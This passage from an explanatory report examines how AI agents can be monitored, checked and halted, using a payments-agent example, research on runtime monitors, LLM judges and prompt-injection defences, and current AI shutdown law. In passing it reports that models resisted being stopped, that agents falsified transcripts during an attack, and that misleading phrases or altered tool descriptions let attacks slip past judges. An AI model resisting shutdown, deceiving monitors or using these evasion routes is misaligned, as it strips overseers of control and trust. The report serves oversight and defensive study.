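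The payments agent could cause a similar rush among the manufacturer's staff. Suppose unreconciled payments stand at $38,000, the agent halts when they reach $45,000, and ten managers each have a $1,000 payment due tomorrow. If they all ask the agent to pay today in case it halts, the seventh payment triggers the halt, although nothing is wrong, and the other three suppliers go unpaid. The company could guarantee that a clerk will make any urgent payment within an hour of a halt, which would give managers less reason to hurry.

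### Software that recognises a test

Volkswagen showed that a company can pass every official test while breaking the rule the tests are supposed to enforce. US regulators measured cars' emissions in a laboratory, using a standard driving pattern. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised this test from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

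Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Their 2014 study reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

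The remedy is to test under conditions that the company cannot predict. The EU, for example, has required road tests for new car models since 2017. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year but lets each firm choose when, so a firm whose shutdown arrangements usually don't work could repair them for the test.

For example, suppose the manufacturer's mechanism for halting its payments agent doesn't work on 10% of days. A scheduled test might never reveal this. Four surprise tests a year would have a 34% chance of finding the problem at least once (1 − 0.9⁴), and twelve would have a 72% chance. The inspector would call without warning, ask a clerk to halt the agent and time how long it took for all payments to stop. Each test would delay some suppliers' payments, so the inspector should let the agent resume as soon as the test was over.

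The law can also make disabling a safety control a separate offence. The US Clean Air Act bans devices that defeat emissions controls, so prosecutors did not have to show that Volkswagen's cars had made anyone ill. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to violate the Act, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

A ban makes cheating easier to punish but does not reliably prevent it. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, despite a ban on doing so. A ban on disabling an agent's halt trigger would also need inspections, and it should allow for honest repairs.

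### Splitting an activity to stay under a threshold

ESMA warns that traders may split a blocked order into smaller ones that each pass, much as a purchasing agent could split an order to avoid needing approval. It expects firms to check the total as well as each order, partly to catch software that keeps sending orders in a loop, as Knight's did. The US market access rule also requires thresholds on the total for each customer and each broker.

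A limit on a total works only if the total includes everything under common control. If the manufacturer split its business into five subsidiaries and gave each one's agent a $50,000 ceiling, the group could have $250,000 in unreconciled payments without any agent exceeding its ceiling. A regulator could set a single ceiling for the group, but it would then need to know which companies belonged to the group.

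Another remedy is to ban splitting. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and dividing a transaction to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was legally earned. But the ban can catch innocent people, such as a shop owner who often deposits just under $10,000 because the shop's insurance covers only that much cash. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of seizures under this law and found that most involved legally earned money. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

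Payment records can also reveal splitting. Suppose the payments agent needs approval above $4,000. If it made 60 payments between $3,900 and $4,000 last month but only 10 between $4,000 and $4,100, someone may be splitting invoices to avoid approval. A reviewer would still have to check the invoices, because some suppliers may charge $3,950.

### Independent records and auditors

All of these remedies depend on accurate records. RTS 6 requires trading firms to compare their own logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other partners, and to do so in real time if the partners supply those records in real time. To hide a trade, a firm would then have to alter its own log and get an outside company to alter its records too. The manufacturer could likewise compare its agent's log with the bank's statement.

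An outside auditor can check the records, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor may get a favourable report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

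This is stronger evidence than a single enforcement case because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. It does not show which change mattered most, and chimney smoke is easier to remeasure than an agent's past decisions. The SEC's settlement with Knight included only some of these protections. Knight chose and paid its consultant, but SEC staff could object to the choice, and Knight could not dismiss the consultant without their approval. The consultant also could not take other work from Knight for two years afterwards.

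Official reports can also be misleading. Cruise, for example, filed a false accident report. Employees may be the only people outside management who know the truth, but they risk their jobs by speaking out. US law forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report securities violations to the SEC, and offers those employees 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million.

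*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of any public money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards encourage reporting, although health care may differ in other ways. Rewards would do little to expose harm that no employee has noticed.

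### Stricter limits after repeated crossings

A regulator can also tighten a limit after repeated crossings, as the Bering Sea salmon rules do. ESMA expects trading firms to count how often their controls block orders and to plan a response to repeated blocks. Several crossings in a short time may mean that the controls are catching mistakes but no one is fixing the cause.

The best evidence for escalating penalties comes from air pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes larger fines and closer scrutiny on factories that break the rules repeatedly. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020) that ending this practice would raise the damage from pollution by 164%, with fines held constant. The estimate depends on the assumptions in their model of how factories decide when to invest in cleaner equipment.

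Escalation also gives a firm more reason to hide its next crossing. If a third month of high unreconciled payments would permanently lower the manufacturer's halt trigger, staff might avoid it by marking payments as reconciled without checking the deliveries. The bank's records would not reveal this, because the payments would be real. An auditor would have to randomly sample the payments marked as reconciled and ask the warehouse whether the goods had arrived.

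## What software can enforce on an AI agent

Auditors and inspectors usually discover a violation after it happens. Software between an agent and its tools can refuse a request before anything happens, but only if it can tell that the request breaks a rule. Computer scientists had partly worked out which rules software can enforce this way long before companies used AI agents.

### Violations that show in the record

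In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if every violation shows in a finite record of past steps. If P is the set of acceptable runs of the program, then for every run σ:

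σ ∉ P ⇒ there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run. If a run breaks the policy, some σ[..i] must already contain the violation, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it.

The manufacturer's rules for its payments agent vary in how well they fit this condition:

| Rule | What the monitor needs | Can it enforce the rule? |
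|---|---|---|
| Never pay an unverified account | The request and the list of verified accounts | Yes |
| Have no more than $50,000 in unreconciled payments | A running total | Yes, with memory |
| Never email one supplier after reading another's contract in the same task | A note of which contracts the agent has read | Yes, with memory |
| Pay every genuine invoice eventually | Knowledge of the future | No |
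| Do not mislead suppliers | The facts, and what each supplier will understand | No |

The duty to pay an invoice eventually does not meet Schneider's condition, because an unpaid invoice could always be paid tomorrow. A 30-day deadline would make the violation visible on day 31, but stopping the agent then would not pay the supplier. The monitor could only warn a person before the deadline.

Software can't enforce the rule "Never send a misleading email" from the agent's record alone, although the rule has the right form because a sent email can't be taken back. Suppose the agent tells a supplier that a delivery was 40 units short. The email is accurate if the goods never arrived and misleading if a warehouse worker miscounted them, but the agent's record looks the same in both cases.

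Rules against leaking secrets are even harder to enforce. Suppose the agent tells a steel supplier that the company will pay no more than $900 a tonne. That figure reveals something about a competitor's price if the agent would have named a different one had the competitor charged more. A monitor can't determine this from one run, because it depends on what the agent would have done in other runs. Schneider therefore concludes that these monitors can't exactly enforce limits on the flow of information.

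A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on emailing one supplier after reading another's contract. Schneider warns that the stricter rule may also forbid acceptable behaviour. A monitor that blocks every action would satisfy any such rule, but it would also prevent the manufacturer from paying anyone.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose actions nobody can undo. For example, a check that can only allow or block a payment cannot guarantee that a confirmation follows every payment. If it allows the payment, the agent may fail to confirm it, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops an agent that was about to comply. Software that held the payment until the confirmation was ready could enforce the rule. A delay before payments become final therefore lets software enforce more rules, and it also gives people time to intervene.

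### Rules that depend on the agent's path

Monitors with memory can be very simple. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and refuses every message in the second state. The manufacturer's rule about contracts needs only slightly more memory, because the monitor must also record whose contract the agent read.

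*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) applies this idea to companies that run many agents. Each policy takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken, the step it proposes and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control ignores the earlier steps, so it would have to ban all emails to stop an agent from sending one after reading a confidential file. Instructions in the agent's prompt make violations less likely but do not rule them out.

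The state of the organisation matters when agents share work. Suppose the payments agent reads a steel contract and asks a second agent to email a rival supplier. The second agent has not read the contract, so a monitor with a separate record for each agent would allow the email. The monitor needs a record that covers both agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same difficulty at a financial firm whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. They present no experiments and leave open how a company should estimate the probabilities.

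A company may also struggle to find every useless or contradictory rule in a long rulebook before the agent starts work. Ray shows that once rules can use two totals that both rise and fall, no program can always determine whether the rules forbid anything. A program can still do this check for simpler rules, such as a daily cap on payments to each recipient or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The $50,000 ceiling is not one of these simpler rules, because its total falls whenever staff reconcile a payment. Software can still enforce the ceiling with ordinary addition and subtraction.

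### Deciding which rules to enforce during operation

Even an enforceable rule may belong elsewhere. Koch proposes six questions for deciding whether software should apply a rule while the agent is working:

- Must somebody prevent the harm before the action, or can they assess it afterwards?
- Can software observe the relevant facts in time?
- Is the rule precise?
- Does it require little social or ethical judgement?
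- Would a mistake be hard to undo?
- Will the record show clearly what happened and who was responsible?

The rule about verified accounts does well on all six questions. A duty to treat suppliers courteously does badly on most of them, and staff can apologise for a rude email, so a monthly review of the agent's correspondence would suit it better. Some duties need both software enforcement and later review. Koch's example is a requirement that a reviewer be able to trace and replay every change an agent makes. Software has to log the changes as they happen, and a person has to replay them later. Koch offers the six questions as a rough guide and has not tested whether companies that use them have fewer failures.

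### Where the check must sit

A written refusal does not stop an agent from acting. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests of several models, agents refused malicious requests in text and then began to carry them out. They had usually recognised that the request was unsafe, but the surrounding software did not treat the refusal as final. In tests, some models have also resisted being stopped, so the check that enforces a halt must sit outside the model.

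The check must also cover the action in its final form. Suppose an employee approves a $3,800 payment to a haulier, and the account number changes before the money leaves. An approval attached only to the invoice would still appear valid. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a final check that ties each permission to the exact payment, the current rules and unexpired evidence. Any relevant change requires a new decision, and each permission works only once. In each of 100 trials of the paper's test program, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produced exactly one transfer.

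Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, acknowledge that their check has limits. It cannot tell whether the evidence is true, so it would pass a payment to a fraudster whose account a clerk had verified by mistake. It does not block other routes to the bank, such as a web browser where an employee is still logged in to the company's account. It also does not guarantee that the bank carries out the payment correctly.

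### When the judge is another model

Some rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal data to outsiders. To enforce them, companies often use a second language model to judge each proposed action. This model will sometimes block a harmless action or miss a harmful one. Ray shows that, for a given amount of information, there is a limit to how far anyone can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Adding software that uses the same information cannot overcome that limit.

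Even a judge with a low error rate becomes more likely to miss at least one violation as an agent attempts more of them over a long task. If the judge has a 5% chance of missing each violation, independently of the others, and the agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance to 5%, the judge could miss only about 0.25% of violations.

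Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were attackers' goals. He set each judge's threshold with a statistical method that guarantees a maximum rate of missed attacks. When the maximum was 5%, every judge blocked everything, probably because half of the 35 attacks is too few for the method to certify that rate even if a judge misses none. At a maximum of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. A company that wants a strong guarantee therefore needs many examples of the harm, which it is unlikely to have if the harm is hard to observe.

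Judges also need to account for where an instruction came from. For the payments agent, the same sentence about new bank details might come from the head of finance or from a forged invoice. Ray tested judges on pairs with the same action and instruction, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a document the agent had retrieved. A small judge rated the unauthorised version, from the document, as riskier in 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. A larger judge did so in 97%. In a separate test, adding one short misleading phrase to the text raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

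Ray then ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks that contained attacks, first without a judge and then with each of two:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Actions blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Smaller judge | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| Larger judge | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most actions, which reduced the completed work by more than a quarter. The larger judge's effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

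Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge, but 5 succeeded only with it. A company therefore cannot use the records of an agent that ran without a check to work out how well that check will perform.

Software that adds several risk scores together can let through an action that one of the risks should have blocked. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a software vendor's example that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% chance of being a request for a password scores 0.38 if the other two risks are absent, so it gets through. If the payments agent used such a sum, a supplier's long history could offset an unverified account. Zabolotnii recommends separate mandatory checks, any of which can block the action. He also proves that, for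 yes-or-no signals, a weighted sum gives the same results as separate checks if its threshold is low enough for any one warning to block.

### Fixed checks can improve completed work

Researchers have built several systems that check an agent's actions as it works. An early one, *AgentSpec* (2025), is a language for writing rules that each specify an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent requests a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the software must ask the user to confirm the payment. *AgentSpec* includes rules for agents that run code, control robots and drive cars.

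*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how such rules affect an agent's work on 50 simulated airline tasks in which a customer asks the agent to change a booking. The airline's software carries out any properly formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, 78% of failures left the wrong data in the booking system without producing an error message.

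Reddy and colleagues added four fixed checks. One blocked cancellations that broke the fare rules, one blocked changes to the number of passengers, one covered baggage, and one required the agent to read a record before changing it. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when the experiment was repeated with three times as many runs. The share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The cancellation check still worked when a customer gave false information to get a cancellation, because it read the booking directly.

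The checks differed greatly in quality. In an audit, all 161 blocks by the cancellation check were correct, but only 2 of the 42 by the baggage check were. In one task, a check repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted solution. A much stronger model, gpt-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. In a retail simulation whose software already enforced its own rules, extra checks did not help.

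These results are encouraging for the rule about verified accounts, which also depends on facts in a database. But Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks and tested them on the same tasks, so the gains will probably be smaller on unfamiliar ones. Their software also lets an action proceed if a check crashes, which avoids needless interruptions but would be a poor choice for payments.

### Limits on what accumulates

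*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tests limits on totals as well as on single actions. It studies the threat of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an invoice containing a command to email a stranger.

RATION takes firm limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. It also uses records of similar tasks to set soft limits on the number of actions, the number of changes to data and the amount of text the model processes. Each soft limit is normally the level that 95% of those past tasks stayed within. The software blocks any action that breaks a firm limit. At a soft limit, it holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider.

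Du and colleagues, led by researchers at the AI company Perplexity, ran RATION on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7%, 16.5% | 80.7%, 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7%, 1.4% | 68.3%, 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5%, 0.0% | 86.0%, 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8%, 0.0% | 77.8%, 80.0% |

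The differences in ordinary work are within the margin of error. A cruder defence, which restricts the agent's tools before it starts, cut successful attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 29.0% of ordinary tasks. RATION's main added burden was computation. In one part of DTap, the models had to process about a third more text.

Du and colleagues also added the limits one kind at a time. On AgentDyn, firm limits on single actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding firm limits on totals cut it to 9.1%, then a list of permitted tools cut it to 5.9%, and the soft limits cut it to 1.4%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.0% to 63.3% when the soft limits were added. When Du and colleagues repeated this on part of DTap, the soft limits stopped no further attacks.

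In RATION, the software multiplies a soft limit by 1.5 after each intervention, so after five interventions an agent can do 7.6 times as much as the original limit allowed. This avoids repeated interruptions during an unusually long task, but it would be unsuitable for the $50,000 ceiling, which must stay fixed.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor could also warn that an agent is likely to break a rule. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested this in *SafetyDrift* with 40 simulated office tasks. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model ran each task several times, producing 357 records.

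One monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It uses these to assign one of five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation. It then uses past records to estimate the probability of moving from each level to the others, and intervenes when the probability of a violation within the next few steps is too high. In 72 test records, it flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps early, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

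These figures do not show that following the agent's steps adds much to knowing the type of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without looking at what the agent did, would therefore catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). Those rates are almost the same as the monitor's.

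The definition of a violation is also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels depend mainly on which tools and files the agent used, and they acknowledge that the labels cannot show whether the agent removed private details from an email. An agent that read customer records and sent a properly anonymised summary could count as leaking data. The payments agent reads confidential contracts and emails suppliers every day, so such a monitor might flag much of its ordinary work.

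### From benchmarks to open environments

Violations should be far less common in business than in benchmarks such as Dhodapkar and Pishori's, where more than half of the test runs contained one. Suppose the payments agent handles 5,000 invoices a month and five of them lead to a leak. With the same error rates, the monitor would catch four or five leaks and raise about 590 false alarms. At that rate, it might be tolerable to hold each flagged email for a clerk to check, but not to halt the agent each time.

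Tests also tend to contain the failures their designers thought of. Zabolotnii tested checks on a coding agent's changes to files. After he improved the checks, they stopped all 87 faults he had constructed. He then had a model from another company write new cases without seeing the checks, and 35 of its 79 faults got through. Some of the 79 were outside what he had designed the checks to catch, but 16 of the remaining 62 still got through. Changing how the software combined the checks' warnings made no difference, because no check had detected those faults.

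Attackers can also adapt. In one part of DTap, 6.4% of standard attacks got past RATION, compared with 12.0% and 15.7% for two kinds of attack that researchers had refined against it. Most of the refined attacks that succeeded exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each task cut the success rate of both refined kinds to 1.2%. RATION did worst on DTap, the largest and most varied of the four benchmarks, which has 14 kinds of work and attacks that another AI agent designs. An agent on the open internet would probably face even more variety.

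The biggest difference is that a benchmark's designers know the right answer. After each airline task, Reddy and colleagues' software compared the bookings with the correct ones. When the payments agent emails a stranger about a disputed invoice, no database contains the correct outcome, and the stranger may never reply. The manufacturer can measure how often its checks block an email, but somebody would have to contact a random sample of recipients to learn how often the checks let misleading emails through.

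## What AI law requires at present

The manufacturer could add most of these checks to its payments agent today. Whether the law makes it do so depends on four questions:

- Must the system be stoppable?
- Must somebody stop it when something goes wrong?
- May a public authority order a stop?
- Does any fixed condition stop it without a further decision?

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, which range from statutes to technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only the first three in this table reach an AI system in operation:

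| Law | Must the system be stoppable? | Must somebody stop it? | May an authority order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if high-risk | The deployer, if it suspects a risk | Yes, through withdrawal or recall |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | No, though a minister may recommend it | Whoever receives an official request | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
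| Vietnam's Law on AI | Not expressly | Developer and provider, after a serious incident | Yes |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | No | No | Only to end a breach of safety duties |
| China's measures on generative AI | No | The provider, for illegal content | Yes, by suspending the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI | No | The provider, on finding a major security threat | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | A licensee that has lost its licence | No, but public lawyers may sue |

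The figure of seven in 40 understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots, which mainly concern users in distress, and nine are technical standards or company commitments. All seven binding requirements are among the other 18. Perez also left out laws that regulate an activity whether or not AI carries it out. For example, the EU's rules for automated trading would require a European firm whose AI agent traded shares to be able to cancel every order at once.

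### Systems that must have a stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then come to a halt in a safe state, but the Act does not define "safe state". If a payments agent stopped with two transfers in a bank's overnight queue, its overseers could not tell from the Act whether that was safe.

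EU law does not yet require providers to install a stop button. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. For now, only two of the three laws, the Korean and the Vietnamese, have stop provisions in effect for running systems.

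Even after 2027, the Act may never require a stop button for the payments agent, because paying suppliers is not on its list of high-risk uses. Ranking job applicants is on the list. If the manufacturer adapted the agent for that purpose, Article 25 would generally make the manufacturer the provider, with a duty to supply a stop button, even though another company still ran the model. The original provider would have to give the manufacturer information and reasonable technical access, unless it had ruled out high-risk uses from the start. Perez warns that this can move the duty to the company less able to stop the system.

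Article 60 of Korea's older law, a provision dating from 2020, lets the head of any central government agency require a company to activate an emergency shutdown, but the science minister may only recommend that companies build one. An agency could therefore order a company to use a shutdown that no law had required it to install. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds funding for research into how such a shutdown might work.

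### Duties to stop a system

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have grounds to think it poses a risk. They must also tell the authority and the provider or distributor. Because the trigger is risk, the deployer need not wait for damage. However, the deployer also decides whether it has such grounds, which Perez calls a self-judging trigger. A company that expects to pay for only 5% of the harm its agent does to outsiders has a financial reason to delay that decision.

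The Act specifies whom each party must tell, but not how the parties should work together to stop a system. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died and two in certain grave or widespread cases. The main attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. Perez adds that none of these parties has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibility more completely than any other national law in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Government agencies may also require a suspension when necessary, whether or not the company has acted. Companies have 12 months to bring systems that were already running into compliance, or 18 months in health care, education and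 finance, but the authority may ask them to stop a system sooner if it could cause serious harm.

The "serious incident" trigger is poorly suited to hidden harm. An agent that deducted $15 a month from each of 300 suppliers would probably never cause such an incident. China's 2026 rules for chatbots that imitate people use a different trigger, the discovery of a major security threat. They also require the provider to store the relevant records when it limits or stops the service. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what to preserve during a stop.

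### Orders from a public authority

European authorities have no power over the stop button itself. They can instead decide whether a system may stay on the market, under three provisions of the AI Act:

- **Article 79** covers risky systems that break the rules. The authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, and must act itself if the company does not.
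- **Article 82** covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are dangerous anyway. The authority must require the company to remove the risk.
- **Article 83** covers formal failings, such as missing technical documents. If they persist, the authority must restrict, prohibit or recall the system.

These powers can affect a running system because the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system's use. But an agent that makes 240 payments each working day could make 3,600 more before the 15-working-day deadline in Article 79.

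Article 93 gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, on which companies build agents. The Commission may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model could stop thousands of sound agents along with the faulty one, so the power is better suited to a defect in the model than to a mistake by one agent's manufacturer.

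Korea's emergency power is narrower, because it applies only to imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and so would not cover a fraudulent invoice. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, since any central agency may use it and no institution exists to coordinate them. No law in force covers the processors, the power supply, or the servers that run an agent and its model. These are three of the six places where Perez thinks somebody could halt an agent.

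The United States has no AI law that lets an official stop a running system, which is partly why the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents but don't give the officials who receive the reports the power to halt a model. Reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

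On 29 September the president and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system. The president called it morally binding. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

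Other governments have gone no further. Perez lists the UK, Singapore, Canada, Australia and India among the countries that had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

### Fixed conditions that stop a system

No law in Perez's survey contains a trigger that would automatically halt an agent such as the manufacturer's. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest. A company that licenses out an AI system must end the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled a required disclosure that content is AI-generated, and the licensee must stop using the system. The condition is specific and requires no proof of harm. But a missing disclosure is a poor proxy for damage by an agent, and the system keeps running for every other licensee.

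Under a Chinese technical document, if a user enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider must suspend that user's access, while the AI system continues to serve everyone else. This count is much like the payments agent's three refused requests.

Two failed California bills went further. One, the PAUSE Act of 2026, covered companion chatbots. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to block the chatbot's replies until a human moderator reviewed the case and decided what to do. The bill combined an observable trigger, an immediate halt and a restart condition. Such a rule is easier to write for companion chatbots than for agents because the signs of danger appear in the conversation, which the operator can read.

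California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would have let companies write their own triggers, which they have a reason to set high.

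### What developers promise after release

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models contains the clearest commitment about models already in use. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that does not find a model's systemic risks acceptable will restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Those risks include loss of control, such as people losing the ability to shut a model down. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, although the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

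Companies' own frameworks mostly concern earlier decisions:

| Framework | Main commitment to stop or wait | Commitment to halt a model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Delay development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about competitors | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | None |
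| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Halt development at a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | None |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2 | Plan how to roll a system back and turn features off | Discontinue an unfit system, or fix it or stop promoting the use |

In its standard, Microsoft asks developers to record how long a rollback takes to reach every place the system runs. A manufacturer could use that figure directly in the margin formula for its own trigger. But Perez notes that none of the four frameworks requires anyone to build a way to stop the system.

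Even a promise to halt development can leave a company much discretion. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. Anthropic did not disclose until August that it had rolled back one model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, so outsiders could not have known at the time whether the company was keeping its commitments or doing more than they required.

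### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an official order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. In August Lieu called for its passage by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, and in October it was still a proposal.

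The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The manufacturer would be exempt, but the developer of the model behind its agent might not be. That developer would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering, cut off particular users or all users, and shut the system down.

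The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after deciding that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
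- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A stop would not be automatic. Before ordering one, the secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the stop and the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, for example by inspection.

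A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. Thirty days of defiance would cost up to $600 million, roughly the most that the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion for refusing to withdraw a model. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but the request would not suspend the order.

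The triggers vary greatly in sensitivity. The damage trigger would miss harm that is spread thinly. If 2,000 manufacturers each used an agent that wrongly deducted $54,000 a year from their suppliers, the total would be $108 million, but somebody would have to find the deductions and add them up. The concealment trigger has no minimum size. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If agents in ordinary use behaved similarly, covered incidents would be common, and the secretary would decide which ones led to a stop.

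The exception for testing could exclude the kind of incident that prompted the bill, because OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents reached the internet. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill also covers only technology that a company makes available to others, and most of the attack came from an unreleased prototype. The secretary could change some of these definitions by regulation.

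### Arguments over the kill switch

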